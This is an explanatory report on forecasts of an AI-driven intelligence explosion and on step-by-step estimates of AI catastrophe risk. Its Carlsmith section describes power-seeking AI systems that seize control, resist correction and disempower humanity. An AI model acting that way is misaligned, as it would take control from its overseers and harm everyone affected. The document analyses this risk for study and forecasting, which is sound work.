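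For this reason, Ord warns that measurements over a limited range cannot establish whether an explosion is under way. An exponent above 1 today is some evidence for it, but the answer also depends on how growth behaves at levels of A that no one has yet observed. The choice of measure matters too. For example, an AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at one kind of task, but it could still be no more intelligent than people in other ways.

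### Efficiency and capability

Using a single number for AI labour also assumes that quantity can make up for quality. If doubling A is the same as doubling the workforce, then enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. By the same logic, enough first-year students could outdo a leading scientist. Tadepalli drops this assumption by dividing research into many tasks, all of which are necessary to some extent. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, so it rises when AI does them better or with less computing power.

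If AI becomes more efficient but doesn't learn to do more of the tasks in AI research, people eventually become the bottleneck and research output stops rising. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and its labour becomes practically free, so all the human researchers work on the remaining 10%. If progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another, total research output can rise to at most ten times its original level. If it can partly make up for it, to the extent that Tadepalli assumes in his central estimate, the maximum is about 370 times.

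Improving capability alone has a different limit. A company might have 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of another 1,000. Teaching the AI new tasks spreads its labour more widely but doesn't add to it, so the company can never have more than the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

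Each kind of improvement therefore has its own version of r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. If the efficiency ratio were 0.9, progress would eventually slow even if the capability ratio rose from 2 to 3. Requiring both conditions to hold helps to explain Tadepalli's headline figure of 49%, since the efficiency condition held in 56% of his draws and the capability condition in 85%.

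This result applies while people still have to do some of the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI can get ever closer to doing all the tasks but never does all of them. If it did, the human bottleneck would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which may be a bottleneck even when AI does all the thinking.

### Bottlenecks and ceilings

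Forethought includes experiments by making research depend on both labour and computing power. Let s be the share of the combined effort that comes from labour, so that doubling the labour while holding computing power fixed multiplies effective research effort by 2^s. The condition for acceleration then becomes

r = λs / β > 1

Forethought's median assumptions correspond to λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and s = 0.5, which give r = 1.2. If experiments needed no computing power, s would be 1 and r would be 2.4. If s were 0.4, r would be 0.96, and progress would slow down after the initial boost from automation. The value of 0.5 for s is an assumption, and a modest error in it would be enough to change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

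The formula also assumes that s does not change with the amount of labour. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI labour and experiments may be strong complements, meaning that neither is of much use without the other. Extra AI researchers would then contribute less and less as they waited for computing power, and r could start above 1 and later fall below it.

Feedback through the economy works in the other direction, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.7, so that software feedback alone is too weak to accelerate progress. If every 10% rise in A led to a 2% rise in the computing power available for research, AI labour would rise by about 12% instead of 10%, and p would go from 0.9 to 1.02. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic feedback to act more slowly than software feedback, because it takes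 time to turn money into data centres. Holding computing power fixed may therefore make a ten-year forecast wrong even if it works for a one-year forecast.

Some accelerations, which Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts, would end because AI is better at improving some parts of its own development than others. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power one of them needs, overall efficiency nearly doubles and then stops rising until the other process improves. Similarly, a part that is already at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve only by a factor of two. Feedback measured during a spurt would be above the threshold, but extrapolating from it would wrongly predict that the acceleration would continue.

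A shortage of computing power to run the finished AI can also delay its arrival. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. In his simulation, if the available supply is eight times what AGI needs when the software is ready, physical limits cause no delay. If the supply is twice what AGI needs, AGI arrives on time but superintelligence is late. If it is three quarters of what AGI needs, both are late. The supply doesn't change R, so the software could already be improving itself before there are enough power stations to run AGI or superintelligence.

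All these models must also include some ceiling on how good software can become. Forethought lowers r by the same amount each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates until r falls below 1. Measured in doublings, that happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and 58% of the way if it starts at 2.4. With a ceiling, an r above 1 implies a period of acceleration rather than infinite progress, and that period lasts longer the further r starts above 1 and the further away the ceiling is.

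Forethought puts the ceiling on software efficiency 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. It based this range partly on a guess about how much better than the human brain a learning system could be, and it calls the uncertainty massive. How r declines as software nears the ceiling is also a guess. Even an r of 1.2 would produce a long acceleration if returns stayed high until software was within one order of magnitude of the ceiling, while an r of 2.4 might produce almost none if returns fell sharply at the start.

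## Estimates of whether AI research is speeding itself up

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r were above 1, fully automated AI research would keep accelerating, at least for a while. Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, but past human research gives some evidence about r. If software efficiency and cumulative research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

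Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a rough estimate of r for algorithms of every kind. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees, a proxy for research effort, grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson have little confidence in the figure.

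### Estimates from past research

They relied more on estimates that Epoch AI had made for particular fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems. The 90% range for its estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the field could have been on either side of the threshold. The estimate also measures the computation needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computation each one uses after training.

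Eth and Davidson raised their estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4 because the data left out improvements made after the main training run and much of the value of new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where computing power stops growing, because past researchers had more of it for experiments every year. The midpoint of that range on a ratio scale is 1.

Progress above and below the threshold can differ greatly within a year. Suppose the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, and software improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, and software would reach any level within three months unless it reached a limit. Neither calculation includes duplicated effort among researchers, which would make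 the pace change more gradually.

### From one estimate to a 60% chance

In Forethought's later report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a median r of 1.2. They started from the estimate for image recognition and adjusted it five times.

| Step | Approximate multiplier | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 |
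| Developers also improve AI after the main training run | 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find easy gains | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Because the steps multiply, an error in any of them changes the result in the same proportion. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden chose a multiplier of 2, between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With 1.7 the final r would be 1.02, and with 2.5 it would be 1.5.

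They allowed for such errors by giving r a distribution that is uniform on a log scale from 0.4 to 3.6. About 58% of that distribution is above 1, which gives their "~60%" chance of acceleration. That chance depends on the centre of the range, which they reached through the five adjustments, and on its width, which they set at a factor of three in each direction.

Their simulations then combine r with the initial boost from automation and the distance to the ceiling. In 57% of runs, software alone produced at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produced at least ten years' worth. Three years of progress at recent rates is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

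The 57% is close to the chance that r is above 1, but they are probabilities of different events. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. Their median guess is that automation would initially make software progress eight times as fast. At that speed, a year of software progress would equal four years of recent progress from both sources. A company could therefore get three years of progress in one year even if research slowed slightly after the initial boost. To get ten years of progress, it would usually need both a high r and a distant ceiling. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and would trust at most one significant figure of its results.

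### Flaws in the measures of effort and progress

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. When they used the number of published papers to measure research effort, the whole 90% range was above 1. Their other method, which used the growth of computing power and staff at OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT, gave an estimate below 1.

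In that method, efficiency grew about threefold a year, computing power 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two thirds of the weight in research effort, based on its estimated share of spending, and staff one third. With growth rates in natural logarithms, this gives

r = 1.10 / (0.67 × 1.30 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Both measures of effort omit relevant research. The count of papers on language excludes work from other fields, such as residual connections, which were developed for image recognition and are now used in language models. The measure based on OpenAI's staff and computers excludes the academic research that the company uses. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

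The measure of progress is also weak. Researchers have an average rate of improvement for language models but no reliable record of how efficient software was each year. Ho and Whitfill therefore had to assume progress was steady, although the arrival of models trained to reason step by step may have sped it up.

Even a perfect estimate of past returns might not apply to automated research. Economists developed the equation behind these estimates for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, but AI could increase research labour by orders of magnitude. The equation also implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes, when in practice some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

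Fixed computing power may matter more than any of these problems. If research effort depends on computing power and labour in the proportions above, an increase in labour alone has only a third of the effect. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates of r should therefore be divided by three, which puts all of them below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduced theirs by only a quarter to account for the lack of growth in experiments. Dividing by three instead would have lowered their median from 1.2 to about 0.5, and the chance of acceleration from 58% to about 21%.

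The rate of software progress is uncertain by a similar factor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) put it at about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. At a tenfold rate, the estimate based on OpenAI would be 2.0 instead of 0.96, or about 0.7 after the deduction for fixed computing power.

But Ho thought some of this progress might depend on larger training runs rather than new discoveries. He cited an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The modern transformer needed about 1/6 as much computation as the LSTM in small training runs and 1/26 as much in runs 30 times larger. Extending the trend to the largest runs, about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold,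 though this figure is very uncertain. A single invention could therefore look like continuing software progress as companies trained larger models. That part of the progress would stop if training runs stopped growing, however many AI researchers a company had.

Ho and Whitfill argue that better statistical analysis of existing data would now add little, and that the field needs experiments. A company could randomly assign computing budgets to its researchers and compare how much they improve its software. It could also test whether improvements found in small training runs work in large ones, or measure how much progress comes from better data. Few organisations could run the large versions of these tests, which require as much computing power as training a leading model.

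### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

The deduction for fixed computing power depends on how easily a company can use labour instead. More researchers might design better experiments and so need to run fewer, or they might spend their time waiting for computers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a company minimises its costs, σ is the percentage by which it raises its computing power per employee when employees become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. When σ is above 1, either input can replace the other, and when it is below 1, a shortage of one eventually limits what the other can achieve.

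Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Directly comparing these changes gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace computing power.

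They then measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of a company's largest models. As those models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than salaries. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing power, as they would if researchers could not do without such experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

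If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ/β above 1, with no deduction for fixed computing power. If σ is exactly 1, the deduction applies, as in Forethought's formula. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

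The following table applies their formula to a company that adds research labour but not computing power, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | unlimited |
| 1 | 32 times | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

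A σ below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration from labour alone, but not a large increase in speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that if σ is 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

The data do not show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the direct comparison, but if that comparison described research correctly, allowing for the size of each company's models should not have changed the answer. They report that both results held in their checks. Yet when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the direct comparison's σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold but within about one standard error of it.

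They also had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different but constant fraction would not change σ. If the fraction changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because the assumption implies that each company could run the same number of experiments every year.

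Whether AI research speeds itself up may also depend on how much AI can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If AI researchers could do this for most new ideas, they would need fewer large experiments. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and a company may find out only by training a large one.

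### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, took a different approach in September 2026. They asked how much a better AI model would have to raise research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is

(growth of efficiency / growth of research effort) × E × 6.5 > 1

E is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from past models, whose scores rose by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The ratio in brackets is therefore 1, and E must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

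At that value, a one-point gain in capability raises research effort by 15%. This eventually raises efficiency by 15%, which adds about one more point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had increased its research effort by more than 15%.

No study has measured E, so Cunningham and colleagues made a generous estimate from staff surveys. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. If all of that uplift came from the 16 points, each point added about 9%, well below 15%. To reach 15% a point, the uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

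This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Only that input varies in the table.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Required increase in research effort per point | Uplift over 16 points that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% | nearly 800-fold |
| 3-fold | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 9-fold |
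| 10-fold | 7% | 3-fold |

(The required increases compound continuously, so the 42% is an ordinary increase of 52%.)

With tenfold growth, the 9% from the surveys would already be enough for AI research to sustain its own acceleration, but with 1.5-fold growth it would be far too low. The threshold is about sevenfold growth, well within Ho's range of twofold to 50-fold. The estimates also measure different things. Ho's tenfold figure covers every stage of training, while the threefold figure covers only the initial stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The 1.5-fold figure is for small training runs and may be more relevant if training runs stop growing.

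Neither result reliably shows which side of the threshold AI research is on, partly because the inputs describe different years. The threefold growth in efficiency is an estimate from 2024, while the uplift accumulated between early 2025 and 2026. Research effort may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort and efficiency had both grown tenfold a year, the ratio would be 1 again and the requirement would return to 15%.

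The 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overstate how much AI helps them and faster work on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same factor. If labour accounts for half of research effort and computing power for the rest, a fourfold uplift in labour only doubles research effort, and each point adds about 4%. A METR survey of technical workers found an uplift of 1.4 to 2, which implies 2% to 4% a point before any such adjustment. These lower figures all fall short of even the 7% requirement.

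However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold uplift came from the last eight points, each added about 17%, enough to meet the original requirement. Cunningham and colleagues think that E is probably rising, since each generation of models has helped researchers more than the one before. They conclude that AI research was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but do not rule out that it soon will be.

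An experiment by METR gives more direct evidence, though only for one small problem. Cunningham and others compared how well AI agents and people could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People's work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but they made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt. Running the agents for longer was therefore a poor substitute for human research, although more capable agents might get further.

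### Acceleration from better research judgement

The AI Futures Project based its estimate of the feedback's strength on research taste instead of growth rates. Research taste is the ability to choose useful experiments and learn from their results, and it plays a large role in the project's December 2025 model. Once AI has automated research, better taste speeds up progress even if the number of experiments stays the same.

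The strength of this feedback depends on how much more the best researchers get from each experiment than typical researchers do, how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and how fast ideas get harder to find. To isolate this feedback, the project ignored improvements in coding and growth in computing power. With Eli Lifland's parameters, each doubling of AI's research uplift took less time than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

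The model behind *AI 2027* had a ratio of about 0.7, and only 17% of the new simulations were that fast. The project attributed most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which it based on how fast AI had moved from typical to top human performance at other tasks. Among the simulations where AI could do all of a company's coding by 2027, 35% had a ratio below the old model's. The speed of progress after automation therefore partly depends on when automation happens, so a forecaster who treats the two as independent will underestimate the chance of an early and rapid change.

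Some of the other 62% of simulations were still fast, because computing power keeps growing in the full model. That model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of an Automated Coder, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He raised the three-year figure more because those processes take longer to have an effect.

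The 38% and Forethought's 60% both describe acceleration without additional computing power, but they estimate different quantities. Forethought treats every kind of software improvement as if it added more AI workers, and starts from the history of image recognition. The AI Futures Project considers only research taste, so coding improvements could push some of its other simulations over the threshold.

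### What AI companies report

Evidence from inside AI companies is more recent than most of the data behind these estimates, but it mostly measures how much AI contributes, not whether that contribution is self-reinforcing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An October securities filing, described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), put a similar measure at more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter. METR's assessment that month put Anthropic's progress at only about twice its historical pace, so research has not become 45 times as fast.

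Other measures come closer to research itself. In April 2026 Anthropic compared its Mythos Preview model with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. The model's choice was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

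Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for that last estimate, and the share of work Claude leads is hard to convert into a speedup. If people did the other 74% unaided and as fast as before, the company would get only about 1.35 times as much done as people alone would. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly led work that would otherwise not have been worth doing.

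Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

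The following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term covers any use of AI to help scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help does not necessarily speed up progress, so the interview may not contradict the October report. The report is better evidence about acceleration because it compares progress with an earlier trend.

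A steady trend doesn't show that r is below 1 either. As long as people still have to steer most of the work, the feedback may be too weak to notice, even if it would be strong enough to sustain itself after full automation. To estimate the feedback's strength, outsiders would need to know how fast each company's algorithms are improving and how it divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues asked companies to publish those figures, and found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for research.

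## Catastrophe estimates built by multiplying steps

The speed of AI research affects when very capable systems arrive, but does not determine whether they cause a catastrophe. Forecasters have no past catastrophes of this kind to count and no trend to extend, so they often list the events that would all have to happen for one to occur, give each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

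The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered AI systems that are better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals could have a reason to seize control and resist correction. Carlsmith estimated the chance that this leads by 2070 to an existential catastrophe, which he defined as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically have.

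| Step | Carlsmith's credence | Overall risk if this step is 5% | Overall risk if this step is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build such systems | 65% | 0.4% | 7.9% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power | 40% | 0.6% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 0.4% | 7.9% |
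| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.6% | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% | 5.4% |

The six credences multiply to 5.1%. The two lowest, both 40%, have the most room to rise. The first is Carlsmith's credence that safe systems will be difficult to build. He reasoned that developers select AI systems by their behaviour and do not directly control their goals, but that strong selection against visible power-seeking might still help a lot. The second is for the step from great damage to the loss of all human control. A world that had suffered a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, might still act in time.

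Lowering the third credence from 40% to 5% reduces the overall risk to 0.6%, and raising it to 95% increases the risk to 12%. A low enough credence in any one step can bring the overall risk arbitrarily close to zero, but even a credence of 100% can't raise it above the product of the other five. A forecaster who expects a catastrophe therefore has to defend a high credence in all six steps, but being sure that one step will fail is enough to conclude that the risk is low.

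In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new credences for the steps. Raising either the third or the fifth credence from 40% to 78% would have been enough to reach 10%. Raising any one of the other four, even to 100%, would not have been enough, as the table shows. Raising every credence by about an eighth of its value would also have reached 10%, but the last credence is already too high to rise that much.

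Small changes to the steps compound quickly when they all go in the same direction. Six steps of 61% each multiply to the original 5%. At 46% each the product is 1%, and at 86% it is 40%. Carlsmith got about the same range when he entered low and high estimates, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The estimates in published reviews of his report varied much more, from well under 0.01% to more than 75%.

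Carlsmith also worried that this method could make the estimate too low. People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also be reluctant to put any step close to 100%, in which case adding steps always lowers the result. He tried a version with three steps (65%, 35% and 20%), which again gave about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in six steps. The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without every step. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

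### A method from the search for aliens

The table gives each credence as a single number, although Carlsmith was unsure of all of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, showed how much such uncertainty can matter when many factors are multiplied. The paradox is that the galaxy has enough stars that it ought to contain many civilisations, yet astronomers have seen none. The usual estimate of the number of civilisations multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form and the share of suitable planets on which life begins.

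The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance of a civilisation at each star. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is then 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10^44. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21% of simulations.

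The expected number of civilisations is still 100 in the second calculation, but the possibilities are spread differently around it. A few draws in which most factors are high produce thousands of civilisations, while the median draw gives about nine and many give less than one. If N is the expected number for one draw, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^(−N). That chance is negligible when N is 100 and large when N is below 1, so the draws with low factors account for almost all of the 21%.

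Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with published estimates of the seven factors. They combined these at random, so one scientist's figure for the origin of life might go with another's for the lifetime of civilisations. The mean was 53 million civilisations in the galaxy and the median was 100, but 30% of the combinations gave less than one. When they used their own, wider ranges, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the share below one was 52%. Most of that spread came from the origin of life, a factor they considered uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, 41% of the combinations still gave less than one.

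### The 1.6% estimate of AI risk

In 2022 a health economist applied this method to AI for an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. The fund estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if advanced AI was built, and said a figure such as 3% would make it change direction.

The economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. He based his questions on Carlsmith's steps, but assumed that somebody would build the AI and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately cause with it. He then used a computer to assemble 5,000 sets of answers, taking the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent, and to multiply the answers in each set together.

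His headline figure was 1.6%. About a third of the simulated worlds had a risk below 1%, more than half were below 3%, and about 8% were above 35%. One very low answer can put a world in the first group, and no high answer can make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves a number unchanged. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

He then compared the answers behind the low-risk worlds (below 3%) with those behind the high-risk worlds (above 35%). The answers about incentives to build AI hardly differed. The answers that differed most were about whether AI that had begun to seek power could go on to disempower humanity. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts put this at about 75%, the others put it at about 50%, and this difference explained almost all of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates. The difficulty of alignment (making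 AI pursue the goals its developers intend) also mattered, and few high-risk worlds contained an answer below 20% on that step.

### Which average to bet on

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds in the 5,000 worlds, converted back into a probability. Each world's probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), and the geometric mean is the 5,000th root of the product of those odds. The ordinary average (arithmetic mean) of the same probabilities was 9.65%.

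A small example shows how two averages can differ so much. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chances and independently of the other. The four equally likely combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but the average is 25%, the same as for two steps known to be exactly 50%. In general, for independent steps X and Y,

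average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y

and the same holds for any number of steps. Spreading out the possible values of a step around an unchanged average therefore lowers the median and the geometric mean of the product, but not its arithmetic mean.

The survey results follow this rule. When a reader of the essay asked the economist to take the arithmetic mean of the answers to each question and multiply the means, he got 9.74%. The simulation's 9.65% differs only because some answers were missing. The 5,000 runs showed how the risk was distributed, but he could have found its mean with a calculator.

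He had contrasted the 1.6% with 18.7%, which he described as the estimate that ignores uncertainty. To get the 18.7%, he took the geometric mean of the odds for each question before multiplying, which gave extra weight to answers close to 100%. About half of the apparent fall came from using an ordinary average for each question instead (18.7% to 9.7%). The rest came from using the geometric mean to summarise the final distribution (9.7% to 1.6%).

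For a bet on whether the catastrophe happens, the right average is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If half of 100 houses have sound wiring and a 1% chance of fire in the next year, and the other half have faulty wiring and a 50% chance, an insurer who does not know which are which should expect about 25 fires. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of only 9%, and premiums based on it would not cover the expected claims.

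The same method overturned the usual answer about aliens because the chance of an empty galaxy depends on the expected number of civilisations, N, through e^(−N). Replacing an uncertain N with its average therefore gives the wrong answer. The chance of a catastrophe is already the average of the possible risks, so averaging does not change it. If Sandberg and colleagues had asked about one star instead of 100 billion, the chance of a civilisation there would have been one in a billion whether or not they included the uncertainty.

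The economist defended the geometric mean of odds because it has done well in comparisons of ways to pool different people's forecasts. He thought it slightly preferable here, though he accepted that there was a reasonable case for the ordinary average. The geometric mean suits forecasters who have each weighed all the evidence about one event. But his simulated worlds were random mixtures of different people's answers, and he described them as worlds we might live in, which makes them more like the houses. The geometric mean is also sensitive to extreme answers, and it rose from 1.6% to about 7% when he dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

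His main argument was that any single number leaves out what a funder needs to know. The owner of one of the houses gains little from learning that the average risk is 25%. If the wiring is sound, ordinary precautions are enough, and if it is faulty, the owner should replace it or move out. The owner should therefore first find out who did the wiring. For the same reason, he wanted more research into whether people could contain an AI that sought power, because the answer would be the best evidence of which kind of world we live in. This argument holds even if the objection to the 1.6% is right. It supports spending on research, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimated odds of a catastrophe before that research is done.

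### When the steps are correlated

The rule for averages holds only if the steps are independent. Suppose the two steps in the example share a cause, so that both are 10% likely or both are 90% likely. The risk is then 1% or 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. If instead one step is always 10% likely when the other is 90% likely, the risk is always 9%. Each step's own average is the same in both cases as it was before.

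With six steps the effect is much larger. If an optimist gives every step 10% and a pessimist gives every step 90%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 53%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 27%. If a simulation instead picks one forecaster's number at random for each step, the average falls to 1.6%. Most of the resulting combinations use the optimist's number for some steps and the pessimist's for others, which matches neither forecaster's view.

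The survey allows a direct test, because the economist also multiplied each respondent's answers without mixing them.

| How the answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed across respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers therefore nearly halved the probability to bet on. The economist called correlation the strongest objection to his method, but replied that the correlations he found were mostly confined to the alignment question and that merging some steps left the geometric mean about the same.

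How much of the correlation to keep depends on where it comes from. If some people simply give high numbers to every question, mixing their answers with other people's removes a bias. But the steps may also have a common cause. If AI turns out to be far more capable than expected, companies will be keener to deploy it, and it will be harder to check its goals or to stop it. A respondent who expects this has a good reason to give several high answers, and mixing them with other people's answers loses the connection between them.

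Each of Carlsmith's conditional credences takes account of the earlier steps having happened, but a forecaster who is unsure of the credences themselves may still be wrong about several of them for the same reason. Sandberg and colleagues treated their factors as independent. They checked two possible links between planets, the spread of life from one to another and bursts of radiation that sterilise many at once, and found that these had only a modest effect.

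### The order and direction of the steps

A list of steps doesn't show when each one happens, and sometimes a catastrophe depends on which of two events comes first. In 2023 the same economist built a version of Carlsmith's argument that accounts for timing. It includes three possible events: a catastrophe caused by AI that people cannot control; a complete solution to alignment, which would end the danger; and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or a permanent global dictatorship. Each simulation draws dates for these events from the survey answers, and whichever event comes first decides the outcome.

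This lowered the risk from uncontrolled AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060, so a model that used only the medians would always put the solution too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected it to arrive in time. Suppose the two dates follow independent bell curves centred on 2057 and 2060. The solution then comes first about 2% of the time if each curve has a standard deviation of one year, and 46% of the time if each has a standard deviation of 20 years.

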